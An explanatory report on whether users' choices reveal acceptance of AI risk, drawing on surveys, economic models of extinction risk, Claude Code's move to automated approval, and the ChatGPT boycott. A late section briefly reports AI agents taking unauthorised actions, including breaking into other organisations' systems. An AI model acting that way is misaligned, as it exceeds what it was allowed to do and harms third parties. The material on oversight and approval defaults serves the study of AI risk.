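Slovic and colleagues take these results to mean that people are dissatisfied with how markets and regulators have balanced risks and benefits. In their work and similar studies, people's acceptance of a risk also depended on how familiar it was, whether they could control it, how fairly it was shared, and whether it could cause a catastrophe. An average death rate includes none of these factors. Accident records also can't show how much risk of an unprecedented disaster people would accept, so economists use models to study acceptable catastrophic risk.

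### Choices that don't reveal acceptance

Starr's method fails when people don't know what risks they are taking. Otway and Cohen point out that people base their decisions on the risks they perceive, while accident records contain only the risks that turned out to be real. The Cato Institute's essay has the same weakness because it assumes that people assess their risks accurately.

Experience with AI corrects some mistaken beliefs but not others. A person who has used an AI agent for a year will know how often it books the wrong train. But if the agent leaks the private files of one user in every thousand each year, the other 999 won't learn this from their own experience. Their renewed subscriptions are good evidence that they can put up with the booking errors, but not that they accept the leaks.

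People may also use AI because they have little choice. Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while 13% feel they have a lot. At least 19% of adults must interact with AI several times a week while feeling they have little say in it. Many of them may have more control than they think, but they don't regard their use as a free decision to accept the risks.

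In other cases, someone else makes the choice. Meta has built its AI assistant into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, which probably explains how it could claim a billion monthly users. Epoch AI warns that it is hard to know how many of them chose the assistant and how many triggered it once by accident. At work, a manager may choose the software, and an employee who dislikes it would have to change jobs to avoid it. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, cited by Stanford HAI, 58% of employees used AI at work fairly regularly but only 53% said they trusted it for work. So at least 5% of employees used it without saying they trusted it, and the true share could be much larger.

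The people harmed by an AI product may not be its users. Anysphere's decision to use a support bot showed that the company expected to gain, not that its customers accepted the risk of false answers.

### When a good choice for the user is bad for society

Even a well-informed user who chooses freely can make a choice that costs society more than it gains. Suppose a self-employed bookkeeper is choosing between two AI products to use for a year. One is an agent that logs in to her clients' bank accounts and pays their bills. The time it saves is worth $500 to her after she pays for the product. She can expect its mistakes to cost her $100 and her clients and their suppliers another $700. The other is an assistant that prepares each payment for her to approve. It is worth $420 to her, and she can expect its mistakes to cost her $50 and others $100.

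| | Agent | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the bookkeeper | $500 | $420 |
| Expected harm to her | $100 | $50 |
| **Her net gain** | **$400** | **$370** |
| Expected harm to others | $700 | $100 |
| **Society's net gain** | **−$300** | **$270** |

She chooses the agent because it leaves her $30 better off than the assistant would. Society loses $300 from her choice, but would have gained $270 if she had chosen the assistant. An economist who took her choice as proof that the agent's benefits outweigh its risks would record a gain of $400 and miss the $700 of harm to other people.

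Her choice of the agent does not show that she strongly prefers it, because her own advantage is so small that small changes would reverse her decision. If the agent's mistakes cost her $140 instead of the $100 she expects, the assistant would have been better for her too. If her clients could recover a tenth of their losses from her, she would owe them $70 with the agent and $10 with the assistant, and she would choose the assistant. A charge of just over $30 on the agent would have the same effect.

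Now suppose a thousand bookkeepers all use the agent, and the harm each one causes to others falls on the other 999. For example, their agents might pay one another's invoices twice or send them to the wrong accounts. Each bookkeeper gains $400 from her own agent and loses $700 because of everyone else's, so she is $300 worse off than if none of them used AI. If they all used the assistant, each would be $270 better off. But a bookkeeper who switches alone gives up $30 and still loses $700 because of the others.

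All of these bookkeepers use the agent, yet if a pollster asked them whether its risks outweigh its benefits, all of them could correctly say yes. A government that looked only at sales figures would conclude that they were happy with the agent, even though every one of them would gain from a rule that made them all switch. The poll would be more useful to that government, although it would not measure how much each bookkeeper stood to gain.

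### When users wish that nobody used the product

Economists have found something similar among users of social media. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 students at American colleges, which tested whether some students use TikTok and Instagram mainly because everyone else does. In the bookkeepers' case, each user suffers from the others' mistakes, but a student may suffer most by staying off social media, because she misses what her friends are sharing and can avoid that loss only by joining them.

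The researchers first asked how much students would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, they used a procedure in which a student's answer determines whether she gets a deal but not its price. For example, if a student says she would leave for $50 and the randomly chosen offer is $60, she leaves and receives $60. If the offer is $40, she keeps her account. Asking for more than she wants could only lose her a deal she would have liked.

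Next, the students imagined that all the participating students at their university were also being paid to leave, and said how much money they would want in that case. Finally, they said whether they wanted all of these accounts, including their own, deactivated, and how much they would pay or need to be paid for it. The researchers told them the mass deactivation would go ahead if two-thirds of the students at their university signed up.

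| Average among users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when the others are also paid to leave | $40 | $36 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave, themselves included | $28 | $10 |

Having TikTok for those four weeks was worth $59 to the average user compared with being the only one without it, and the usual reading of revealed preference would treat that as the app's value. But compared with a month in which none of the students had it, TikTok made the average user $28 worse off. The researchers estimated that 64% of TikTok users and 48% of Instagram users would have been better off if the platform did not exist. When asked why they stayed, users most often cited the fear of missing out.

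Some students may have wanted everyone to leave because they dislike technology companies or seeing people stare at their phones. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people can give up without feeling excluded. Students valued these apps even when they considered everyone losing them, so a general dislike of phones or technology can't easily explain the result for social media.

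Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would ever happen, and so treated the question as hypothetical. In the Instagram study, they gave it about a 45% chance on average, and those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it. The amounts may well differ for older users or other platforms. The dollar figures come from the 2023 working paper, and the article Bursztyn and colleagues published in the *American Economic Review* in 2025 reached the same conclusion.

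A comparable study of AI would ask students how much they would want to be paid to give up chatbots for a month, and whether they would pay for their whole class to give them up. Their answers would probably depend on what they use chatbots for. In Epoch AI's poll, 58% of AI users had used AI to look up information in the past week. This is like using a map app, because it matters little to the user whether other people do it too. Using AI for job applications is more like using TikTok, because an applicant who writes her own letter may look careless if most others polish theirs with AI, even if all of them would prefer that nobody used it.

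People may also like a product and still want its makers to slow down. In a survey of American consumers by Bursztyn and colleagues, 91% of iPhone owners said they would prefer a new model every other year to one every year. Respondents gave up nothing by answering, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment. But sales records could not have revealed this preference, because buyers can't choose a slower release schedule. An AI subscriber who would like developers to release new models less often is in the same position, since if she cancelled, she would lose the product and hardly affect the schedule.

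The same method could test whether users of risky AI would welcome a move to safer kinds. Researchers could ask people who use agents how much they would want to be paid to switch to a drafting tool while others in their profession kept using agents, and how much they would pay to have everyone in the profession switch.

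## How do the available options and defaults change the risk people take?

People will accept more risk from an AI system when their alternatives are poor than when a safer system offers nearly the same benefits. Defaults can also affect how much risk people take, because someone who never opens the settings takes whatever risk the seller chose.

An alternative can lower the risk a person should accept, even if she is no more cautious than before. For the bookkeeper choosing between an agent and an assistant, the agent is worth $500 a year before counting the cost of its mistakes. Without an alternative, she would keep using it until those mistakes cost her $500. But the assistant leaves her $370 better off after its own mistakes, so once she can buy it, she should give up the agent as soon as the agent's mistakes cost her more than $130.

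The most harm she should accept from a risky product is therefore its benefit minus her net gain from the next best option. If a new version of the assistant were worth $50 more to her, her limit for the agent would fall from $130 to $80, even if the agent stayed the same. Comparing a technology with nothing overstates the risk it can justify. This is a further problem for Starr's method, because he valued electricity by the income the country would lose without it.

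### Trading growth against catastrophe

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones makes this kind of comparison for a whole society. He imagines an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% a year to 10% but might kill everyone. In one of his models, the danger comes only when society adopts the AI. If humanity survives, it enjoys the faster growth from then on.

A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should adopt the AI if the expected welfare with it, allowing for the chance that everybody dies, is higher than the welfare without it. The highest risk worth taking is:

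maximum risk = 1 − (welfare without the AI ÷ welfare with the AI if humanity survives)

To use this formula, Jones has to compare the value of being alive with the value of being richer. He assumes a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000. The average person there consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times that.

He also needs to know how much welfare people get from extra consumption. Under the simplest assumption he considers, called logarithmic utility, every doubling of a person's consumption adds the same amount to her welfare, however rich she already is. If the planner also discounts future welfare by 2% a year, as Jones's figures for impatience and mortality imply, lifetime welfare is proportional to:

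6 + *g*/0.02

Here *g* is the growth rate. The 6 is the value of being alive at today's standard of living, and the rest is the value of future growth.

| Option | Growth | Welfare if humanity survives | Highest risk worth taking for 10% growth instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 2% | 6 + 1 = 7 | 1 − 7/11 = 36% |
| Safer AI with no catastrophic risk | 6% | 6 + 3 = 9 | 1 − 9/11 = 18% |
| Risky AI | 10% | 6 + 5 = 11 | |

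If the only alternative is ordinary growth of 2%, the risky AI is worth using if its one-off chance of extinction is at most 36%. If a riskless AI already provides 6% growth, that limit falls to 18%. The riskless AI delivers half of the extra growth, so it halves the risk worth taking for the rest.

Suppose the real risk is 25%. The expected welfare from the risky AI is then three-quarters of 11, or 8.25. That is better than 7 but worse than 9, so the planner would adopt the risky AI only if no safer one existed. Because the decision depends on the lack of a better option, it doesn't by itself show that this society considers fast growth worth a one-in-four chance of extinction.

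A safer AI can have this effect without being perfectly safe. If it carried a 5% risk, the limit for the risky AI would be 22%, still well below 36%. The model assumes, but does not show, that a safer design could deliver so much of the growth.

### How the result depends on the utility function

Most people would think a society reckless if it accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction to become richer. Jones gets such high limits on acceptable risk only when he assumes that doubling consumption is worth as much to a rich person as to a poor one. Economists often assume instead that the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer. The coefficient of relative risk aversion measures how fast it falls. The coefficient is 1 for logarithmic utility, where every doubling is worth the same. Above 1, there is a limit to how much welfare consumption can provide.

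The table shows the highest risk worth taking for 10% growth under three coefficients. The 2% growth column follows Jones's results, and the other column uses 6% in the same formula.

| Risk aversion | If the alternative is 2% growth | If the alternative is riskless AI with 6% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 36% | 18% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 0.4% |

Raising the risk-aversion coefficient from 1 to 2 lowers the limit on acceptable risk much more than adding the safer AI does. But adding the safer AI has a larger proportional effect when people are more risk-averse. It lowers the limit by three-quarters at a coefficient of 2, compared with half at a coefficient of 1, because at 2 the first few percentage points of extra growth bring most of the welfare that growth can bring. At that coefficient, even an AI that made everyone infinitely rich overnight would justify a risk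 of only 7.1% if the alternative were ordinary growth.

The limits rise again if AI also saves lives. Jones considers an AI that halves the death rate, so people in his model live 200 years on average instead of 100. With a coefficient of 2, the limit rises from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life keep their value when people are already rich.

This result also assumes that people have no other way to get the longer lives. Suppose a riskless AI that worked only on medicine could also halve the death rate, but without speeding up growth. According to Jones's formula, the limit for the risky AI would then fall from 29% to about 4%, because nearly all of the risk had seemed worth taking for the sake of better medicine, which people could now get safely.

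In a simpler model, Jones lets society decide how long to run a dangerous AI that raises consumption by 10% a year. If each year of use brings a 1% chance of extinction, a planner with logarithmic utility should run it for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, but there would be a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4%. If the danger is 2% a year, the AI isn't worth running under either level of risk aversion. Jones says he made up both danger levels, so the model can't be used to decide whether to run such an AI. But it shows that the right decision can change within the range of what experts consider possible.

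In *The AI Dilemma* (*American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), Jones notes that his models leave out another option, which is to wait. If safety research can lower the risk, it may be best to delay using the AI until it does. He also points out that people with low incomes gain more from growth and should be more willing to take the risk than rich people, so no single limit would suit everyone.

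### Why another model gives much lower limits

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about an AI that takes over the economy's main decisions. They expect such an AI to raise growth far more than Jones assumes, perhaps to 30% a year, because slow human decisions would no longer hold the economy back. But if its goals differ from ours, it may kill everyone. They compare this gamble with a world in which AI never takes over and the economy grows by 1.75% a year.

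With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%, they find that a planner with logarithmic utility should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45%. With a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit is 0.28%. (Their text gives 0.0028%, but their results table gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.) With a coefficient of 2, it is about 0.001%, thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

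Much of this gap comes from different assumptions about how good life already is. Jones fixes the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, whichever coefficient he uses. Growiec and Prettner set welfare at zero for a person who can barely survive, so the value of a year of life today depends on the utility function. Their limits imply that it is worth about 11 years of consumption with logarithmic utility, about 430 with a coefficient of 1.5, and about 47,000 with a coefficient of 2. At $40,000 a year, the last figure comes to nearly $2 billion for one year of one person's life. Their lowest limits are therefore hard to take literally, but their work supports Jones's conclusion that the utility function matters enormously.

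Growiec and Prettner's choice of alternative, by contrast, makes their limits higher. They describe a middle scenario in which very capable AI arrives but people stay in charge, with faster growth than today and no extinction risk from AI, but they don't use it as the alternative when they calculate the limits. If they did, and it gave 6% growth, the 0.28% limit would fall to about 0.15%.

Both models describe how much risk a planner should accept when counting everyone's losses. A company would bear only a small part of those losses, so it may take far more risk, even if a good alternative is available.

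### How programmers supervise a coding agent

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, face a smaller version of the same choice many times a day. Until August 2026, manual approval was the default, and users who found it tedious could let the agent run without asking.

In early 2026, new users let an AI agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which reported on Anthropic's usage study. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when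 something goes wrong.

Growing trust probably explains some of the rise from 20% to 40%. Anthropic points out that part of the rise may come from users changing the default to suit a preference for independence as they get to know the product. Distrustful users may also have quit long before their 750th session.

The cautious option also takes more time on some jobs than on others. Among companies that build on Anthropic's models directly, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be partly because approving one edit takes a second, while approving every step of a long project could take all day.

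By the middle of the year, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. About half of command-line users had written a standing rule that let commands run without approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

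But when the agent presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time. At these rates, in a session with 60 permission requests and one plan, a user would refuse about two of the requests but have about a 40% chance of rejecting the plan.

A 97% approval rate could come from users who read each request and find nearly all of them harmless, or from users who click "yes" without looking. Anthropic accepts that most requests were probably routine but suspects that many users had stopped reading them. The rejected plans suggest that users do exercise judgment when they are asked once about the whole job. But a programmer may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous, so the 39% doesn't measure how much risk she refuses to take.

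An irritating safety measure can also drive people to the most dangerous option available. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted automated review because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers toward skipping the checks entirely. An engineer who skipped them may have accepted an unchecked agent only because she disliked answering dozens of questions more than she feared an accident.

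### The change of default in August 2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made automated review of each action the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The previous default was to ask the user to approve each action, and users can still choose that option. Customers on the Enterprise plan or using Claude Code through cloud providers at first had to opt in to automated review, though Anthropic planned to change their default too. On October 22, Anthropic announced that automated review would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

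Anthropic says automated review was at least as safe as typical human approval in tests it ran or commissioned. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, because customers get more from an agent that can work for hours without interruption.

The effect of the new default on risk depends partly on who switches to it. Suppose 25 of every 100 sessions run without checks, and a person approves each action in the other 75. An unchecked session causes $10 of expected harm, and a session under automated review causes $4. Moving the 25 unchecked sessions to automated review would prevent $150 of expected harm. Moving the other 75 would prevent another $150 if human approval leaves $6 of expected harm per session, but would add $75 if users review actions carefully enough to reduce that to $3.

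The change in default probably reached people who approved each action more easily than it reached people who had switched off the checks. Users who had never touched the setting got the new default automatically. Those who had chosen another default might see one message asking whether they wanted to switch, and those who had pinned a setting kept it.

The announcement, including its October update, doesn't give the share of users who kept automated review. Even that figure would be hard to interpret. A week before it changed the default, Anthropic stopped charging users on these plans for the extra computing that the review requires, so the lower price may explain some of any increase in its use in late August.

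### Which tasks people would hand over

Unlike records of use, surveys can cover settings and tasks that people haven't tried. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want an AI agent to do if it could do the whole task. The study included 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each participant considered one random task from each area.

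Participants were most willing to delegate travel tasks, such as booking a trip. Their answers for travel averaged 2.40 on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task). The average was 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, the lowest of any area. Across all areas, 15% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none".

Averages can hide sharp disagreement. In communication, a quarter of participants would hand over the whole task to AI. In personal finance, 17% would, while 19% wouldn't let AI do any of it, so any single default for an agent that manages money would be wrong for many of its users.

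People who trusted the agent more wanted it to do more, which was the clearest pattern in the data. One extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with almost half a point more delegation. But participants may have answered the questions about trust and delegation from one general feeling about the agent. Worry about privacy had no clear connection with delegation after the researchers controlled for trust, expected savings and other factors.

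The researchers also asked participants who wanted at least some help to describe how the agent should work. In about 48% of usable answers, participants wanted it to carry out the task itself, and in 66% they wanted it to assist or work alongside them. Many wanted both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps control of important decisions. One participant wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes."

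Only 8.8% of the answers, including that participant's, explicitly asked to keep the right to review, approve or override what the agent did. The true demand is probably higher, because the question didn't mention approval and some people may have taken it for granted. People who wanted no AI involvement weren't asked. But with so few explicit requests, the study is better evidence that people want to share the work than that they want to approve each step.

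People may care more about approving an agent's actions once they have watched it act. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, for five everyday tasks. One was to write and send an email to a professor from a test account. The students trusted the agent least with this task (3.10 out of 5) and most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). When the agent acted without showing them what it was about to do, they were unhappy even if they rated the result a success.

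These findings can fit with the larger survey, where respondents were enthusiastic about delegating communication. A person may want an agent to write her entire email and still want to read it before it goes out. If she were asked how much of the task the agent should do, she could reasonably answer "the entire amount", and a company that relied on that answer might set its agent to send emails without asking.

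The study of students is small and can't show exactly what bothered them about the email. They may have worried that it couldn't be unsent and that other people would see it, and they may also have found writing to a professor awkward. They were less wary of having the agent check which version of an assignment to hand in, even though the stakes were higher, perhaps because the agent only checked the files and didn't submit anything.

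### What a choice shows after the menu changes

When the available settings change, a user's new choice can reveal preferences that her earlier choices could not. The table shows what her choices before and after August 2026 would suggest, assuming she knew about all three settings after the change.

| Setting before | Setting after | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | Automated review, by default | She doesn't mind the change enough to reverse it |
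| Approved each action | Switched back to approving each action | She values her own control more than the time it takes |
| No checks | Chose automated review | She wanted fewer interruptions, and accepted the danger to get them |
| No checks | No checks | She still expects any extra protection to be worth less than what it costs her |

When Anthropic replaces manual approval with automated review as the default, users who switch back give the strongest evidence of their preferences, because switching takes effort. Users who stay with the new default give the weakest evidence, and those who never noticed the change give none. If a user would keep whichever of the two settings was the default, Anthropic has decided how much risk she takes.

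Employers sometimes choose the default for their workers. Anthropic reports that Garner Health, a healthcare company, made automated review the default for all 550 of its employees.

Comparing users before and after August 14 would mix the effect of the default with the effects of the lower price and of any new models released around the same time. Enterprise customers could serve as a rough comparison group for the weeks when they still had to opt in. But they are larger organisations with their own security rules, and their administrators could already make automated review the default, so any difference between them and other users might not be due to the change in default.

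## Do customers choose or pay for safer AI?

Some customers leave an AI company when they dislike how it behaves, and in one experiment people paid to be sure their data wouldn't leak. But neither finding shows that customers choose the least harmful AI. They usually can't tell which one that is, and much of the harm falls on other people.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

In early 2026, the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" or lose its contract. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced that it would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Quiroz-Gutierrez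 (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, describes users spreading "Cancel ChatGPT" and posting guides to moving to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

The market research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a single day that weekend. It also estimated that US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. On Saturday, Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States.

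We can't tell from the 295% how many people left. If 50,000 Americans delete ChatGPT on an ordinary day, about 200,000 did that day. Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at around 900 million worldwide. The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, claimed 2.5 million signatures. If every signatory had left, ChatGPT would have lost less than 0.3% of its users. Alberto also considers a much larger loss of 10 million users. If 5% of them had been paying $20 a month, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month, which over a year is about 0.4% of its $30 billion revenue target for that year.

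The App Store chart ranks apps by new downloads, so Claude's first place is also less impressive than it sounds. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that, the week before the boycott, 44% of US adults said they used ChatGPT and 6% said they used Claude. Most Americans who wanted ChatGPT therefore had no need to download it.

### What the users objected to

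The boycotters were reacting to military use and OpenAI's conduct, not to any measurement of safety. ChatGPT had not become more likely to invent facts or leak files. Some users gave political reasons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) mentions anger at a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. QuitGPT had begun in January, before the Pentagon deal.

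The two companies also stated similar limits on military use. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company's agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. A user could reasonably doubt whether those terms would hold, or resent OpenAI for taking a contract that its rival had lost on principle, but those are judgements about the company's character.

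A developer's character matters to safety, since part of what people mean by safer AI is that its developer is careful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also cited safety in refusing, saying that today's AI is too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons. But one public decision is weak evidence of how careful a developer usually is. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* quotes Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. She agreed that such systems don't belong in weapons, but blamed Anthropic for years of hype that had encouraged the military to rely on them.

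The boycott does show that some people will act on harm to others, since few of those who deleted ChatGPT are likely to have expected an autonomous weapon to target them. They gave up very little, though, because another chatbot was available for free. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey of 388 mostly technical users in late 2025. Of those who gave complete answers, 82% already used at least two chatbots, so they could boycott one and keep using another. Respondents who used Claude tended to choose it for the quality of its answers, but safety wasn't among the nine reasons the questionnaire offered, so the survey can't show whether safety mattered to them.

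By Monday, Altman had said that OpenAI's deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy" and that he would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. Customers may have pushed him to do this, but he also had to answer to his employees. OpenAI changed the contract, not the design of its product. The people who moved to Claude did not change the deployment mix either, because they replaced one general-purpose chatbot with another.

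### How much of the change lasted

People kept deleting ChatGPT for weeks. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), Sensor Tower's own account, puts the peak in the week of March 9–15, when deletions were about three times ChatGPT's average. But Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT only from March 1 to 5, and in May ChatGPT became the fastest app to reach a billion monthly users.

A second research firm, Apptopia, estimates how many Americans open each chatbot app on an average day. The table shows each app's share of daily users among the seven largest apps, from Apptopia's monthly briefs, *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026).

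| Month in 2026 | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| January | 1.5% | 45.3% |
| February | about 4% | 42% |
| March | 10% | 38.7% |
| April | 13.1% | 38.1% |

ChatGPT's market share was falling long before the boycott. It fell from 69.1% to 45.3% between January 2025 and January 2026, or about two percentage points a month (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). It fell at about the same rate from February to April, the period that includes the boycott. If the boycott had permanently driven away a large part of ChatGPT's users, the decline should have become steeper.

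Claude's growth lasted into the summer, and its share reached about 17% in May. It is unclear how much of that growth the boycott caused, because Anthropic was also advertising more. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Claude was 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic ran advertisements during the Super Bowl in early February. The advertisements mocked OpenAI's plan to show ads in ChatGPT, and Claude then stayed in the top ten. By Huang's figures, Anthropic spent nearly 13 times as much on US advertising in the first three months of the year as it had a year earlier.

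People were also finding Claude more useful. The proportion of its users who quit each month fell from 55% in August to 36% in February. Apptopia concluded in March that Claude's success was largely due to a better product and advertising, and not necessarily to sympathy over the Pentagon dispute. The table partly supports this view. Claude's share grew to about two and a half times its size in February, with nearly all of that growth coming before the boycott, and grew at about the same rate in March. But that rate is much harder to sustain from 4% than from 1.5%, so Claude's growth might well have slowed in March without the publicity.

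Many of Claude's new users kept ChatGPT. The share of Claude users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58% in January to 66% in May, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT". Huang, by contrast, thinks that many people who deleted ChatGPT switched to Claude. Both can be right if the switchers were a small part of Claude's growth. Figures in Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* fit this explanation. Claude's monthly US downloads rose by 6.75 million between January and March, while downloads of all chatbot apps together rose by 6.46 million, so the other apps' combined monthly downloads fell by only about 300,000.

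Apptopia found that ChatGPT users spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT in the 30 days after they downloaded Claude. In the three other pairings it examined, such as Grok users who downloaded ChatGPT, people spent more time in their old app than before. But ChatGPT users may have turned to Claude because it did some jobs better, so the drop doesn't show that they wanted safer AI.

Payments are a stronger sign of commitment than downloads. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses email receipts to track a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of those who had paid only for ChatGPT were still paying for it, compared with 72.5% of those who had also paid for Claude. Of those who had paid for both, a quarter now paid only for Claude and 5% only for ChatGPT.

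These figures cover the period of the boycott but don't isolate its effect. People who pay for two similar products have an obvious reason to drop one, and YipitData warns that the figures show only an association. To estimate the boycott's effect, researchers would need the same retention rates for an earlier six-month period. Card payments analysed by the firm Indagari show that Claude's paying customers grew by about 75% between January and mid-May, and The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) notes that the growth continued after the spike in March. Growth from a protest alone would probably have faded sooner. The boycott probably introduced many people to a product that was already improving, and most of those who stayed probably did so because they liked it.

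### Demand after the incidents with AI agents

From late July to September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' systems. These disclosures come closer to testing demand for safety than the boycott did, because they were about what AI systems had done.

Americans used chatbot apps less in August, but the decline had begun earlier. Apptopia found that daily use fell 3.4% that month, to 13.9% below its May peak, excluding Microsoft's Copilot, which was being merged into another app. Nearly four-fifths of the drop since May had happened by July, mostly before the first disclosures, and use fell more slowly in August than in the previous two months.

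Claude did worse than the average app in August, when its daily users fell by 7% and its downloads by 11%. But its daily users had already peaked in June. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026) cites YipitData figures showing fewer Claude sessions a day and more cancellations in both July and August, while ChatGPT regained momentum after OpenAI launched several products in July. Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed incidents, so the disclosures alone can't explain why Claude declined and ChatGPT recovered.

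Claude's US downloads rose to about 4 million by October, their highest since June, according to HeadTopics' *Apptopiaデータ分析* (2026), a Japanese summary of Apptopia's data. The summary wrongly attributes Meta's Muse to Anthropic, so it may contain other errors. If the figure is right, the disclosures didn't stop new users from trying Claude.

None of this rules out an effect from the disclosures, because nobody knows how use would have changed without them. If new products would otherwise have raised daily use by 2% in August, the actual fall of 3.4% would mean that the disclosures, or something else, had reduced use by about 5%. If use would have fallen by 3.4% anyway because people were on holiday, the disclosures had no effect. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers need a control group, such as similar people who hadn't heard the news.

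Other apps make a poor control group. *GenAI Chatbots* (Blacker, 2026), written for Apptopia, reported that Meta AI's share jumped from 15% in June to 18% in July. Meta AI then gained users in August while most of its rivals lost them, but because its growth had started earlier, the August gain may not mean that worried people were moving to a company with fewer incidents in the news.

Monthly averages can also hide a brief reaction. The boycott of ChatGPT included a surge of deletions over one weekend, but it is hard to see in ChatGPT's monthly share, so a smaller protest in August could easily have gone unnoticed.

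Companies' choices may be better evidence of demand for safer AI than the use of chatbot apps. A company about to give an agent access to its computers has much more reason to reconsider after an agent breaks into another company's systems than someone who asks a chatbot for recipes. Big Technology reports that logins to Claude through corporate accounts had roughly quadrupled since March, but that figure combines the months before and after the disclosures, so it doesn't show how companies responded to them.

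Apptopia suggests that some Americans who dislike AI keep using it because they think they would fall behind without it. They are like the students who stayed on TikTok because their friends were there. Bad news about AI might make them wish more strongly that nobody used it, without giving any one of them a better reason to stop.

### Paying for a guarantee against leaks

An experiment can provide the control group that app data lack. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) asked 610 people to shop on an imaginary website. Participants earned coins that they could exchange for money, at 50 coins to the dollar. A standard basket earned them 20 coins, while a basket personalised by AI earned them 35 but required them to give the AI some personal data. If the data leaked to a seller's pricing algorithm, they would face a price 30 coins higher in the next stage.

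The researchers told some participants that the chance of a leak was 30%, and told others only that it was between 10% and 50%. Control groups faced the same possible price increase, but from a random draw instead of a leak. Any difference between these groups and the others would come from people's feelings about privacy, because the money at stake was the same.

With a 30% chance of a leak, the personalised basket was worth 35 − (0.3 × 30) = 26 coins on average, more than the standard one. About half of the participants who knew the odds chose the personalised basket, whether the danger was a leak or a random charge. Among those who didn't know the odds, 56% chose it in the control group, 42% when information about their preferences could leak, and 34% when their age, gender and income could leak. So people seem to have minded the threat to their privacy mainly when they didn't know the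 odds.

Participants then bid for a label that would let them use AI in a second round with no chance of a leak. As in the TikTok study, a random draw set the price, so they had no reason to bid more or less than the label was worth to them. The label couldn't be worth more than 15 coins, because anyone who disliked the risk could take the standard basket and give up only the difference between 35 and 20. Participants who had used the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, and those who had avoided it bid 13.6.

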